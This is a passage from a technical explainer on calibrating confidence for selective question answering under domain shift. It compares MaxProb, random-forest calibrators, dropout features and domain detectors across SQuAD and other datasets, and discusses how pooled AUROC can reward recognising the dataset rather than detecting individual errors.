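Without probabilities, the calibrator has only the two lengths. It can separate the kinds of questions the base model tends to get right from those it tends to get wrong, but it has little basis for ranking two answers of the same length from passages of the same length. The base model is right on 81% of questions in SQuAD, its best dataset, so even selecting exactly the SQuAD questions would barely meet an 80% accuracy target and would miss a 90% target. The lengths do contain some information, because they give a risk-coverage area of 26.41, while a random ranking of the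 same answers would have an expected area of about 40.

### Features that did not help

Kamath and colleagues also tried question length and the word overlap between question and passage as features for the calibrator, but left both out. Adding question length lowered coverage at 80% accuracy from 56.06% to 55.85%, and adding overlap as well lowered it to 55.51%. Coverage at 90% accuracy rose by less than 0.1 percentage points each time.

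Their explanation is that these features can predict correct answers in one dataset and wrong answers in another. In SQuAD, a long question may share more words with the passage, which helps the base model find the answer. In HotpotQA, a long question may join two conditions, which is difficult for a model trained on SQuAD. One HotpotQA question, for example, asks which eighth child and youngest son of Queen Victoria the doctor John Wickham Legg was recommended to as medical attendant. A calibrator that had learned from SQuAD that long questions are easy would be too confident on questions like this.

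Word overlap could mislead a calibrator in the same way. Many SearchQA questions appear word for word in their passages, which gives them the highest possible overlap, yet the base model does worst on that dataset.

Kamath and colleagues offer their explanation as a hypothesis, and the evidence for it is weak. The losses total about half a point, and a forest can lose that much by splitting on features that add nothing new. If the hypothesis is right, question length should help a calibrator trained and tested on SQuAD alone, and should do the most harm to one trained on other datasets and tested on HotpotQA. The published results are averages over all pairs of datasets, so they can't confirm either prediction.

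### When a feature transfers

The argument about question length suggests that a feature helps in a new domain only if it relates to correctness there in roughly the same way as in the calibrator's training data. Kamath gives an example from sentiment analysis, where the word "funny" is positive in film reviews but negative in restaurant reviews. A classifier trained only on film reviews would wrongly count the word as positive in restaurant reviews, however many film reviews it had.

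The condition applies to the features jointly. Let $g(\phi)$ be the calibrator's confidence for a feature vector $\phi$. To rank answers well within a new domain, it is enough that answers with a higher $g(\phi)$ are more often right there. A mixed test set is more demanding, because the system ranks questions from both domains in one list. The same feature vector should then mean about the same chance of being right in either domain:

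$$P_{\text{new}}(\text{right} \mid \phi) \approx P_{\text{source}}(\text{right} \mid \phi)$$

MaxProb meets the first requirement, since higher values go with higher accuracy both on SQuAD and elsewhere. It does not meet the second, because the same value corresponds to much lower accuracy outside SQuAD.

Adding passage length can bring the two sides of the equation closer together if long passages account for much of the difference in accuracy. It should help less on Natural Questions, where passages are almost as short as SQuAD's but the base model is far less accurate. A calibrator that had learned to accept answers from short passages would accept too many of the model's wrong answers on this dataset.

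A developer can't check the condition on unknown out-of-domain data, but can compare the domains that have labels. If long questions tend to be answered correctly in one domain and incorrectly in another, question length is a risky feature. Agreement between two known domains is encouraging but doesn't guarantee that a third will follow the same pattern.

Kamath suggests that a system could estimate the domain of each input and weight its features accordingly. This could help with the word "funny" if the system had labelled reviews of both films and restaurants. The system would have no suitable weights for a domain unlike any in its training data.

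The condition also makes it hard to apply conclusions about features from tests on a single distribution. Dong and colleagues measured how unfamiliar an input was by its probability under a language model and its number of unknown words. Removing both measures made little difference, which they attribute to most of their test examples resembling the training data. Such measures might help more on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar questions.

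### Dropout features

The probabilities in the seven features come from a single run of the base model. Another way to measure uncertainty is to disturb the model slightly and check whether its answer holds up. Dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's units, is normally used only in training, to prevent overfitting. At test time, Kamath and colleagues run the base model $K = 30$ times on the same question, with a different random set of units off each time. If $\hat{p}_k(\hat{y})$ is the probability of the answer $\hat{y}$ in run $k$, its mean and variance are

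$$m = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \hat{p}_k(\hat{y}), \qquad v = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \left(\hat{p}_k(\hat{y}) - m\right)^2$$

In another invented example, a model scores two answers in five runs each. The first answer gets probabilities of 0.70, 0.75, 0.68, 0.74 and 0.73, and the second gets 0.95, 0.30, 0.88, 0.52 and 0.95. Both have a mean of 0.72, but the variance is 0.0007 for the first and 0.07 for the second, so the second answer's probability depends much more on which units are on.

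The dropout version of the calibrator takes the five highest probabilities from the average of the 30 distributions and adds the negative variance as an eighth feature. The two lengths stay the same.

The variance is a poor confidence score on its own. One likely reason is that an answer with a probability of 0.10 in every run has a variance of zero, so it would rank above an answer whose probability moves between 0.85 and 0.95. A calibrator also receives the average probability, so it can avoid this mistake by treating low variance as a good sign only when that average is high.

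Variance did better in semantic parsing. Dong and colleagues found that the dropout measure correlated with F1 at 0.59 on the first dataset and 0.76 on the second, slightly higher than the 0.52 and 0.73 for the network's own probability. Their test examples mostly resembled the training data, and they scored whole programs instead of short spans, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

Dropout features raise the calibrator's coverage at 80% accuracy by about four points, but they require running the base model 30 times per question instead of once. They also require access to the model's internals, unlike the original seven features.

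## Training the calibrator on a mix of domains

A single MaxProb threshold is too strict for familiar questions and too lenient for unfamiliar ones. In experiments by Kamath and colleagues, answers with a score of 0.6 were right about 80% of the time on SQuAD but only about 45% of the time on other datasets. Suppose a system with a threshold of 0.6 withheld 100 answers from other datasets that scored just above the threshold, and instead showed 100 SQuAD answers that scored just below it. It would lose about 45 right answers and gain about 80, with no change in coverage. Moving the threshold can't make this swap, because both groups have nearly the same score.

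MaxProb tends to be lower outside SQuAD, but not by enough to match the drop in accuracy. Part of the mismatch arises because SQuAD has one reference answer for each training question but accepts several for each test question, so the model's accuracy is higher than its probabilities. When Kamath and colleagues allowed only one reference answer at test time, MaxProb was well calibrated on SQuAD, which implies an accuracy of about 60% at a score of 0.6. Accepting several answers could therefore explain up to 20 points of the 35-point gap. MaxProb was still overconfident on the other datasets.

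### Two uses for a sample of unfamiliar questions

A developer with a small labelled sample of unfamiliar questions can use it to train a calibrator or to train the base model further. The 2020 experiment compares these two uses. Its base model is BERT-base, the smaller of the two original BERT models. It was trained on SQuAD for two passes through the data.

Kamath and colleagues train the mixed calibrator, the random forest described above, on 1,600 questions each from SQuAD and the known domain, and tune it on another 400 from each. A SQuAD-only version uses the same number of questions, all from SQuAD. For the alternative, they add the 2,000 known out-of-domain questions to the base model's training data and rank its answers by MaxProb. The results are again averages over the 20 pairs of known and unknown datasets.

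| Confidence score | Base model's training data | Risk-coverage area (× 100) | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | SQuAD | 20.54 | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | SQuAD | 19.27 | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on the mix | SQuAD | 18.47 | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| MaxProb | SQuAD and known domain | 19.61 | 51.8% | 22.8% |

At 80% accuracy, the mixed calibrator leads MaxProb by 7.8 points. A calibrator trained only on SQuAD already gains about 5.4 of those points, and the mix adds the other 2.4. At 90% accuracy, the SQuAD-only calibrator gains 5.6 points and the mix adds 2.7. The unfamiliar questions therefore account for only about a third of the gain.

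A calibrator trained only on SQuAD helps with other datasets, possibly because SQuAD passages also vary in length. If the base model does worse on the longer ones, the calibrator can learn to lower its confidence for long passages. But a random forest can't extrapolate, so if the longest passages in its training data have 400 tokens, it treats a passage of 750 tokens exactly like one of 400. Adding questions from NewsQA, where passages average 599 tokens, would let the forest learn how often the base model is right on much longer passages.

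Retraining the base model increases coverage less than either calibrator does. The mixed calibrator's area is 1.1 points lower than the retrained model's, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.01 to 1.69 for the difference. The calibrator also did better at every sample size Kamath and colleagues tried. They give no interval for the smaller difference between the two calibrators, which measures the value of the mix. The 20 pairs reuse the same five datasets, so they are weaker evidence than 20 independent tests.

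Averaged over the four choices of known domain, retraining raised the base model's accuracy by 6.0 points on SearchQA, 4.6 on Natural Questions and 3.5 on TriviaQA, but lowered it by 1.0 on HotpotQA and 0.4 on NewsQA. The largest single gain came from adding SearchQA questions, which raised accuracy on TriviaQA from 48% to 57%. But the retrained models remained far less accurate on unfamiliar questions than on SQuAD, and MaxProb still had to rank both kinds in one list.

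### Which extra questions the system answers

Kamath and colleagues also report the average shares of answered questions that come from SQuAD and from the unknown domain. Multiplying these shares by the average coverage gives the approximate number of questions answered from each source, for a test set of 8,000 questions at 80% accuracy.

| | MaxProb | Mixed calibrator |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD questions answered, out of 4,000 | 2,380 | 3,030 |
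| Accuracy on those | 92% | 89% |
| Unfamiliar questions answered, out of 4,000 | 1,480 | 1,450 |
| Accuracy on those | 58% | 60% |

With the calibrator, the system answers about 650 more SQuAD questions than it does with MaxProb, and about 30 fewer unfamiliar questions. The MaxProb threshold that keeps overall accuracy at 80% also excludes many SQuAD answers that are probably right. The calibrator gives lower scores to unfamiliar questions, so the system can accept more SQuAD answers without accepting many wrong answers to unfamiliar questions.

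The 80% target applies to the whole test set, and neither system comes close to it on unfamiliar questions, where about 40% of the answers are wrong. The calibrator's advantage nearly disappears when the test questions all come from SQuAD or all come from the unknown domain.

### A replication with a different split

Xie and Wang repeated the comparison in *Know When To Abstain*, a Stanford course project that has not been peer reviewed. Robin Jia, who co-wrote the 2020 paper, mentored them, so the work is not fully independent. They used the same six datasets and the same type of base model, and again averaged over 20 pairs. The table compares coverage at 80% accuracy.

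| Confidence score | Kamath and colleagues | Xie and Wang |
|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 48.2% | 50.2% |
| MaxProb, retrained base model | 51.8% | 51.7% |
| Calibrator, SQuAD only | 53.7% | 51.3% |
| Calibrator, known domain only | – | 48.7% |
| Calibrator, mix | 56.1% | 57.7% |

The mixed calibrator's total gain is nearly the same, at 7.5 points instead of 7.8, but the split is reversed, with only 1.1 points from having a calibrator and 6.4 from the mix. A calibrator trained on the known domain alone did worse than MaxProb, so the benefit came from combining the two domains. The combination lets the calibrator compare the base model's accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

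The features may explain the difference. Xie and Wang used gradient-boosted trees. They left out passage length and added question length, the variance of the five highest probabilities and 12 attention features. Attention scores are weights that determine how much each token draws on every other token inside BERT. For each attention feature, Xie and Wang found the question token least connected to the passage and recorded the strength of its strongest connection. A low value could mean that the base model ignored part of the question.

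Removing the attention features lowered coverage from 57.7% to 53.8%, much as removing passage length did in the 2020 experiment. If the relation between attention and correctness differs outside SQuAD, a calibrator can't learn the difference from SQuAD alone, which would make the mix more valuable, but this explanation is untested. Xie and Wang don't report whether their SQuAD-only calibrator had as many training questions as the mixed one, so some of the 6.4 points could come from a difference in the amount of data.

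Varshney and colleagues found that a calibrator trained only on SQuAD did slightly better than MaxProb when the test set had no SQuAD questions. On the same five unfamiliar datasets, the area was 45.93 for the calibrator and 46.73 for MaxProb.

Mixing domains did not help in visual question answering, where models answer questions about images. *Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning from Your Peers* (2023) added known out-of-domain data to the training of a selector, which plays the same role as a calibrator. The selector then did worse on unknown out-of-domain data, which the paper notes contradicts the 2020 finding. The mixed test set was 90% familiar questions and 10% questions from AdVQA, a dataset of questions that people wrote to fool such models. These deliberately difficult questions may have little in common with ordinary unfamiliar ones, so the known data could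 have been a poor guide to AdVQA. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that all unfamiliar data will help.

### Averaging over dropout

The case for a calibrator is weaker if it is practical to run the base model 30 times per question with dropout. The simplest score from these runs is the average probability of the answer.

| Confidence score, with dropout | Base model's training data | Risk-coverage area (× 100) | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
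|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability | SQuAD | 18.35 | 57.5% | 29.6% |
| Average probability | SQuAD and known domain | 17.72 | 59.6% | 30.4% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | SQuAD | 17.84 | 58.4% | 34.3% |
| Calibrator trained on the mix | SQuAD | 17.31 | 60.0% | 35.0% |

The average probability alone gives higher coverage at 80% accuracy than the mixed calibrator without dropout (57.5% against 56.1%), and it requires no unfamiliar questions or second model. The coverage is probably higher because switching off units changes the base model's predictions more on unfamiliar questions, which lowers the average probability of an answer that had a high probability in a single run.

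With dropout, retraining the base model is also almost as good as training a calibrator at 80% accuracy, where the mixed calibrator leads by only 0.4 points. The lead grows to 4.6 points at 90%. An operator who needs 80% accuracy and has the compute for 30 runs would therefore gain little from a calibrator, while one who needs 90% could answer noticeably more questions with it.

At 90% accuracy, most of the advantage comes without unfamiliar data. The calibrator trained only on SQuAD improves on the average probability by 4.7 points, and the mix adds another 0.7. At 80% accuracy, the SQuAD-only calibrator adds 0.9 points and the mix adds another 1.6. Together with Xie and Wang's results, these figures show that the value of the mix depends on the features and the accuracy target.

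### Which known domains help

The mixed calibrator had a smaller area than MaxProb for all 20 pairs of known and unknown datasets in the 2020 experiment, and the gains were larger when the two datasets were similar. TriviaQA and SearchQA, which both use passages from web searches, helped each other the most. NewsQA, the only other dataset whose passages don't come from Wikipedia, helped with both. No other dataset helped much with HotpotQA, which Kamath and colleagues attribute to its multi-hop questions.

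The table shows the coverage at 80% accuracy that Xie and Wang give for each pair. Parentheses mark results where the calibrator's known data came from the test domain.

| Known domain | HotpotQA unknown | NewsQA unknown | SearchQA unknown | TriviaQA unknown | Natural Questions unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (MaxProb) | 35.4% | 52.0% | 46.9% | 55.8% | 61.2% |
| HotpotQA | (49.8%) | 57.5% | 51.2% | 65.4% | 64.6% |
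| NewsQA | 48.7% | (59.8%) | 51.8% | 66.0% | 66.0% |
| SearchQA | 47.5% | 58.1% | (52.1%) | 67.1% | 65.4% |
| TriviaQA | 49.1% | 59.3% | 52.5% | (67.7%) | 66.6% |
| Natural Questions | 43.8% | 56.4% | 51.8% | 66.0% | (66.5%) |

TriviaQA is again the best choice of known domain for SearchQA, and SearchQA for TriviaQA, but only by a narrow margin. For SearchQA, the best and worst choices differ by 1.3 points, and even the worst improves on MaxProb by 4.3 points. On most of these datasets, training the calibrator on some unfamiliar data matters more than using the most similar data.

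Coverage on HotpotQA rises by 8 to 14 points, the largest average gain of any dataset, which conflicts with the 2020 finding. Passage length may not do much to distinguish HotpotQA from SQuAD, since HotpotQA passages average only 232 tokens. The attention features could help more, because a model trained on SQuAD may attend to only one half of a two-part question. If that is right, whether a known dataset is similar enough to help depends partly on which features the calibrator uses, and the 2020 result may be due as much to the seven features as to the difficulty of multi-hop questions.

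Zhang and colleagues found a larger difference between known domains. They trained one calibrator on SQuAD and HotpotQA and another on SQuAD and Natural Questions, using the 2020 features including dropout, and tested each on the four remaining datasets. Coverage at 80% accuracy rose from 38.3% to 39.7% with HotpotQA as the known domain, and from 45.9% to 51.5% with Natural Questions. The two test sets contain different questions because each leaves out the calibrator's own known domain, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training data. In Xie and Wang's results, average coverage on the three datasets that can test both calibrators is 58.0% for each known domain.

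Probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, show a similar pattern in large language models. According to *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), probes that predict correctness transfer between factual datasets such as TriviaQA and Natural Questions, but poorly between types of task.

### What the calibrator gets wrong

Kamath and colleagues manually examined the calibrator's errors for two pairs of datasets. For each pair, they sampled 100 answers that had high confidence but were wrong by exact match, and 100 that had low confidence but were right. They drew each sample from the 1,000 most extreme cases, so the percentages below describe the worst errors rather than errors in general.

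With NewsQA as the known domain and TriviaQA as the unknown one, 62% of the base model's answers counted as overconfident errors were valid alternatives or spans slightly different from the reference. With HotpotQA as the unknown domain, the share was 34%. Kamath notes that many of these mismatches would disappear if the other datasets accepted several answers per question, as SQuAD does.

At 80% accuracy, the system with the mixed calibrator gives an average of about 900 answers per test set that are scored as wrong, close to the 1,000 from which the sample came. If the sample is representative of these answers, a human judge would accept about 92% of the system's answers on the TriviaQA mixture and 87% on the HotpotQA mixture, instead of 80%. The same correction would probably raise MaxProb's accuracy too, so it doesn't increase the calibrator's advantage.

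Correct answers received low confidence for several reasons. On TriviaQA, 45% of these cases required connecting expressions that were far apart, sometimes including the article's title. In one passage, for example, "the tire company" refers to Michelin, which is named many words earlier. SQuAD and NewsQA passages rarely require such long connections. In another 25%, the passage didn't contain enough evidence for the answer. One question combined several conditions about dog breeds, but the passage mentioned only two of the breeds. Finally, 16% of the cases contained wording that would be unusual in the training data, such as "said bye bye" for "banned".

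On HotpotQA, 65% of the right answers with low confidence were the only plausible spans in their passages. One question asked for a length, and the passage mentioned only one. The base model could have found it by looking for any length, without the reasoning that the question was meant to test. Kamath and colleagues regard the calibrator's low confidence as justified in such cases. That is reasonable if the aim is to trust only answers that the model has good grounds for. But selective question answering counts any right answer as a success, and withholding these lowers coverage. The calibrator's inputs, text lengths and probabilities, also give no direct evidence of how the base model found an answer, so its low confidence may have nothing to do with the missing reasoning.

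### When samples of the test domain are available

The calibrator outperforms retraining only on domains that the developer can't sample in advance. When Kamath and colleagues used 2,000 questions from the test domain, retraining the base model and using MaxProb gave an area of 16.35, compared with 17.87 for a calibrator (lower is better).

Retraining does better here mainly because it corrects wrong answers. With 2,000 SearchQA questions in its training data, the base model's accuracy on SearchQA rose from 18% to 60%. Accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 43% to 55% and on HotpotQA from 45% to 54%, with smaller gains on the other two datasets. At these accuracies, a perfect ranking would give the retrained models an area of about 6.2, against 9.6 for the original. The retrained system's area is about 10.1 points above its best possible value and the calibrated system's is about 8.2 points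 above its own, so the calibrator still ranks its base model's answers better.

Training a calibrator on SQuAD plus a different unfamiliar dataset gives more than half the improvement of training it on SQuAD plus data from the test domain. The area under its risk-coverage curve, where lower is better, is 19.27 with SQuAD alone, 18.47 with the different dataset added, and 17.87 with test-domain data added. Xie and Wang's results are consistent with this, since a calibrator that had seen TriviaQA did slightly better on SearchQA and Natural Questions than one that had seen the test domain.

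A developer with enough labelled questions could use some to retrain the base model and the rest to fit a calibrator to the retrained model's answers. The 2020 experiment did not test this combination, so it doesn't show how much of each gain would remain when the two methods are used together.

### How many known domains

Kamath et al. and Xie and Wang each used one known domain at a time, so their results can't show whether 500 questions from each of four datasets would work better than 2,000 from one. Variety should help somewhat, because a calibrator that has seen only SQuAD and NewsQA can't distinguish patterns that hold for unfamiliar questions in general from those peculiar to news articles. If it also sees TriviaQA and HotpotQA, a pattern that holds only for news will fit the training data less well. But each domain would supply fewer examples, and the calibrator might not learn any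 of them properly.

Zhang and colleagues trained calibrators on 1,000 questions from each of the six datasets, but tested them only on modified versions of SQuAD. One version added a misleading sentence to each passage. With the 2020 features, the six-dataset calibrator had 24.7% coverage at 80% accuracy, compared with 25.4% for a calibrator trained on the misleading passages. Zhang and colleagues did not train a calibrator on fewer datasets for this test, so the effect of the number of domains is unknown.

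The closest evidence comes from probes on large language models. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) found that probes trained on a single dataset failed to generalise, and assembled 49 datasets to train broader probes, for which 800 examples from each dataset were enough. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), some probes trained on a single domain also failed on others. A probe trained on all the domains did well on each of them, but it had already seen every one in training.

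## Detecting errors or recognising the domain

In the 2020 experiments, a calibrator could raise coverage on a mixed test set without being any better than MaxProb at telling right answers from wrong ones within each dataset. The base model answers 81% of SQuAD questions correctly but averages only 39% on the other five datasets, and passage length often indicates which dataset a question came from. A calibrator that lowered its score for every answer from a long passage would rank most unfamiliar questions below most SQuAD questions, which could be enough to raise coverage.

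To see how large this effect could be, suppose a score is 1 for every SQuAD question and 0 for every other question. All the scores within a dataset are tied, so the AUROC for any single dataset is 0.5. But a mixed test set also contains pairs of right and wrong answers from different datasets. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, splits a pooled AUROC into the two kinds of pair:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

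Bulut groups answers by maths problem, but the formula holds for any grouping. If the groups are domains, $\lambda$ is the fraction of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which both come from the same domain. At accuracies of 81% and 39%, $\lambda$ is 0.41. In the other 59% of pairs, the right answer is the one from SQuAD 87% of the time. A score that ranks every SQuAD answer above every answer from the other dataset, but can't rank answers within either dataset, therefore has a pooled AUROC of 0.41 × 0.5 + 0.59 × 0.87, or about 0.72. It would be 0.68 with TriviaQA as the unfamiliar half and 0.81 with SearchQA, where the base model is least accurate.

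### The domain as evidence about an answer

A good confidence score should still take the domain into account. By the law of total probability, the chance that the base model's answer to an input $x$ is right is

$$P(\text{correct} \mid x) = \sum_d P(d \mid x)\, P(\text{correct} \mid x, d)$$

where $P(d \mid x)$ is the probability that $x$ came from domain $d$. Suppose the base model gives an answer a probability of 0.6, which goes with an accuracy of about 80% on SQuAD and 45% elsewhere. If the passage length makes SQuAD 90% likely, the best estimate is 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.45, or 0.765. If it makes SQuAD only 10% likely, the best estimate is 0.485. (This assumes that length reveals nothing more about correctness once the domain is known.) MaxProb gives both answers the same rank, while a score that recognises the domain correctly puts the first one higher.

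The calibrator can learn the terms of this sum only for SQuAD and the known domain. Its score for a question from a new domain in effect reflects the accuracy it learned for whichever of the two the question resembles. Two invented domains illustrate two ways this can go wrong. As in the earlier invented example, the calibrator gives 0.85 to an answer from a short passage and 0.53 to one from a long passage, and the threshold is 0.7.

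In one hypothetical domain, the questions look familiar but are hard. The passages are encyclopaedia paragraphs of 140 tokens, and each question asks for an exception, such as which of four rivers does not reach the sea. The base model matches the words of the question and confidently picks a river that does, so it is right only 30% of the time. Its answers have the lengths and probabilities of good SQuAD answers, so the calibrator scores them at about 0.85 and the system shows them all, including the 70% that are wrong. Natural Questions and versions of SQuAD with a misleading sentence in each passage are milder, real cases.

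In the other domain, the questions look strange but are easy. The passages are 750-token sections of appliance manuals, and a typical question is how long the warranty lasts, when the section contains only one period of time. The base model is right 90% of the time, but the calibrator scores these answers at about 0.53 because the long passages in its training data came from TriviaQA, where the model was right about half the time. At that score the system abstains, so it withholds 90 right answers for every 10 wrong ones.

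The calibrator might rank answers well within each domain but place a whole domain too high or too low in the mixed ranking. The 2020 experiments could not reveal whether it placed an unfamiliar domain too low, because the base model was less accurate on all five unfamiliar datasets than on SQuAD, so lower confidence in unfamiliar questions was right on average in every test.

### A detector trained on the same features

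Kamath and colleagues tested how well recognising the domain would work on its own. They trained the same kind of random forest on the same features and the same mixture of SQuAD and known out-of-domain questions, but had it predict whether a question came from SQuAD rather than whether an answer was right. They used the predicted probability that the question came from SQuAD as the confidence score.

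The table compares the detector with the earlier scores and with a perfect detector, which would rank every SQuAD question above all others but order the questions within each group randomly. The values for the perfect detector follow from the base model's accuracy on each dataset.

| Confidence score | Risk-coverage area (× 100) | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
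| Trained detector | 24.23 | 37.9% | 14.3% |
| Perfect detector (calculated) | 25.50 | 51.2% | about 0% |
| MaxProb | 20.54 | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Calibrator trained on the mix | 18.47 | 56.1% | 29.4% |

The trained detector does worse than MaxProb on every measure. Kamath and colleagues rightly conclude that this approach can't identify the unfamiliar questions that the base model would get right, but the detector also has trouble recognising SQuAD. At 80% accuracy, it falls 13 points short of the perfect detector, which could answer all the SQuAD questions at 81% accuracy and a few others. One likely reason is that it had seen only one unfamiliar dataset. If it had learned to pick out NewsQA by its long passages, that cue would have helped little when the test questions came from Natural Questions.

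A perfect domain detector would beat MaxProb by three points at 80% accuracy, so the experiment understates what recognition could achieve. But the calibrator does better still. At 90% accuracy it answers 29% of the questions, while a perfect detector would answer almost none, so the calibrator must also be ranking answers within domains. MaxProb does this too, and it is one of the calibrator's features. Kamath and colleagues do not compare the calibrator with a score that combines MaxProb and the true domain, which would be needed to tell whether the calibrator adds anything to MaxProb except the domain.

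The trained detector measures more than the domain. Its inputs include the softmax probabilities, which tend to be higher on SQuAD, so it gives higher scores to answers in which the base model is confident. This would explain how it reaches 14% coverage at 90% accuracy, when a perfect domain detector can't reach that accuracy at all.

### Where the extra answers come from

If the calibrator outperformed MaxProb by recognising the domain, its extra answers should be mainly to SQuAD questions. The earlier counts for the 80% target fit this. The share of SQuAD questions answered rises from about 59% with MaxProb to 76% with the calibrator, while the share of other questions answered stays near 37%. The pattern is the same at the 90% target. These shares are approximate because they combine averages over all 20 pairs of datasets.

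| At 90% accuracy | MaxProb | Calibrator |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD questions answered | 29% | 46% |
| Accuracy on those | 97% | 94% |
| Other questions answered | 14% | 13% |
| Accuracy on those | 71% | 72% |

The additional SQuAD answers are right about 77% of the time at the 80% target and 89% of the time at the 90% target. Lowering the MaxProb threshold for SQuAD alone might have a similar effect.

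We can roughly compare the two rankings on the unfamiliar half of the test set, because both scores select almost the same number of questions there. At the 80% target, the calibrator selects about 35 fewer wrong answers than MaxProb out of 4,000 questions, and about the same number of right ones. At this point on the curve, the calibrator therefore ranks answers within an unfamiliar dataset only slightly better than MaxProb, if at all.

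### Test sets from a single domain

Recognising the domain does not help when all the questions come from the same one. Kamath and colleagues varied the share of SQuAD questions in the test set from none to all, and retrained the calibrator on a matching mixture each time. The calibrator's area under the risk-coverage curve was clearly lower than MaxProb's only when the test set mixed SQuAD questions with others. It was almost the same when the test set had no SQuAD questions or nothing else.

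The calibrator's advantage over MaxProb disappeared when the test questions were all from SQuAD or all unfamiliar. This is the best evidence in the 2020 paper that recognising the domain accounts for much of the gain. If the lengths and additional probabilities helped the calibrator find errors that MaxProb misses within a domain, some of the advantage should have remained in both cases. The evidence is less direct for unfamiliar questions, because the calibrator in that test had trained only on the known dataset, unlike the mixed calibrator of the main experiment. That result is also an average over five datasets, so gains on some could have cancelled losses on others.

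A calibrator trained only on SQuAD does no better than MaxProb on SQuAD, but its coverage on a mixed test set was 5.4 points higher than MaxProb's. Both results make sense if the calibrator learned to assign lower confidence to answers from long passages, and if passage length predicts errors weakly within SQuAD but strongly across datasets. The same feature can therefore indicate difficulty during training and domain at test time, and training a calibrator to predict correctness does not require it to distinguish the two.

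### Datasets in the base model's embeddings

Richer features may make the domain even easier for a calibrator to recognise. Zhang and colleagues used embeddings, lists of 768 numbers that represent the question and passage inside the base model. They plotted the embeddings of SQuAD and HotpotQA questions in two dimensions using linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions that best separate labelled groups. A straight line could separate the two datasets almost completely, but right and wrong answers were much harder to tell apart. The embeddings therefore seem to indicate the domain even when passage length is a poor guide to it, as with HotpotQA.

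The plot shows what information is easiest to extract from the embeddings, but not what a calibrator does with it. A calibrator can combine all 768 numbers, and some combination that doesn't show up in two dimensions might separate right answers from wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues' tests on unfamiliar questions don't show whether a calibrator finds such a combination, because the researchers report a single result for four datasets together. The accuracy of Kamath and colleagues' base model ranged from 18% to 48% on the same four datasets, so a calibrator could improve its result on the combined set just by giving low scores to SearchQA questions.

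### Ranking answers within an unseen domain

The most direct test would be to train the calibrator on SQuAD and a known domain as before, but score it on one unseen dataset at a time. All the answers being ranked would then come from the same dataset, so recognising the dataset could not improve their ranking. If the calibrator had a higher AUROC than MaxProb on the same answers, it would be detecting errors that MaxProb misses. If their AUROCs were equal, the calibrator's advantage on mixed test sets would come from how it ranks the domains against each other.

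*LPDS*, a 2026 study of variations on the same problem templates, has a suitable way to combine such results. *LPDS* (2026) computes an AUROC for each template and weights it by the number of right-wrong pairs. With datasets in place of templates, the average is

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} = \frac{\sum_j r_j w_j\,\text{AUROC}_j}{\sum_j r_j w_j}$$

where $r_j$ and $w_j$ are the numbers of right and wrong answers in dataset $j$. This is the within-domain term of Bulut's formula. For equal numbers of questions, SearchQA would have about 0.6 times the weight of TriviaQA, because the base model gets so few of its questions right.

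The closest existing result for small calibrators comes from Varshney and colleagues, who trained a calibrator on SQuAD and tested it without SQuAD questions. It lowered the area by only 0.8 points. That calibrator had seen no unfamiliar questions in training, so the result doesn't show what the mixed calibrator would do.

More recent studies have measured how pooling datasets affects results for other models. *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* (2026) found that a model's highest probability separated its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.820 on the pooled datasets and 0.62 to 0.86 on individual datasets. According to the study, the pooled figure is too favourable because confidence can tell right answers from wrong ones partly by distinguishing between datasets.

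Krsteski and Meyer (2026) found a more extreme case in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, where they predicted which of 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks would be hard for AI agents. When they gave every task the average difficulty of its benchmark, the AUROC for predicting success was 0.806, although this estimate can't rank tasks within a benchmark. Some of that score comes from differences between agents, not tasks. Giving every task the same difficulty still produced an AUROC of 0.715, because the calculation also includes each agent's ability and better agents succeed more often.

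Krsteski and Meyer then removed the differences between benchmarks by standardising difficulty within each one. Their full set of features predicted standardised difficulty with a rank correlation of 0.399 when the training data included other tasks from the same benchmarks, and 0.225 when they held out the whole benchmark. The correlation fell from 0.107 to 0.017 for embeddings alone, but only from 0.193 to 0.137 for the entropy of a language model's next-token predictions. Some information about difficulty therefore carried over to unseen benchmarks, and more of it came from measures of uncertainty than from representations of the text.

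*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) reports a more favourable result for learned predictors. A small neural network was trained on a language model's hidden states to decide when the model should abandon a maths problem. After training on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the network beat all the baselines on the much harder problems of OlympiadBench, at every rate of abstention. Training on OlympiadBench and testing on GSM8K also worked, though performance fell slightly further below that of a network trained on the test dataset. Each test used a single dataset, so recognising the dataset can't explain the gains. However, both datasets consist of maths problems, so this transfer is easier than the one from Wikipedia questions to *Jeopardy!* clues.

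### From datasets to individual questions

Even a single dataset mixes easy and hard questions, and a predictor may recognise the hard ones without detecting errors in particular answers. Researchers can test this with language models by sampling several responses to the same question and checking whether the predictor ranks the correct ones above the incorrect ones.

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, tested four measures of how certain a model is about each token it generates, using five models and three sets of difficult maths and science questions. For every model and every measure, certainty separated questions the model usually gets right from those it usually gets wrong better than it separated right from wrong responses to the same question. For GPT-OSS-20B, all four measures were close to chance at separating responses to the same question, while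 for Gemma 4-E4B certainty did fairly well at both tasks. Information about the question's difficulty appeared early in a response, and the weaker information about whether the response was correct was concentrated near the end.

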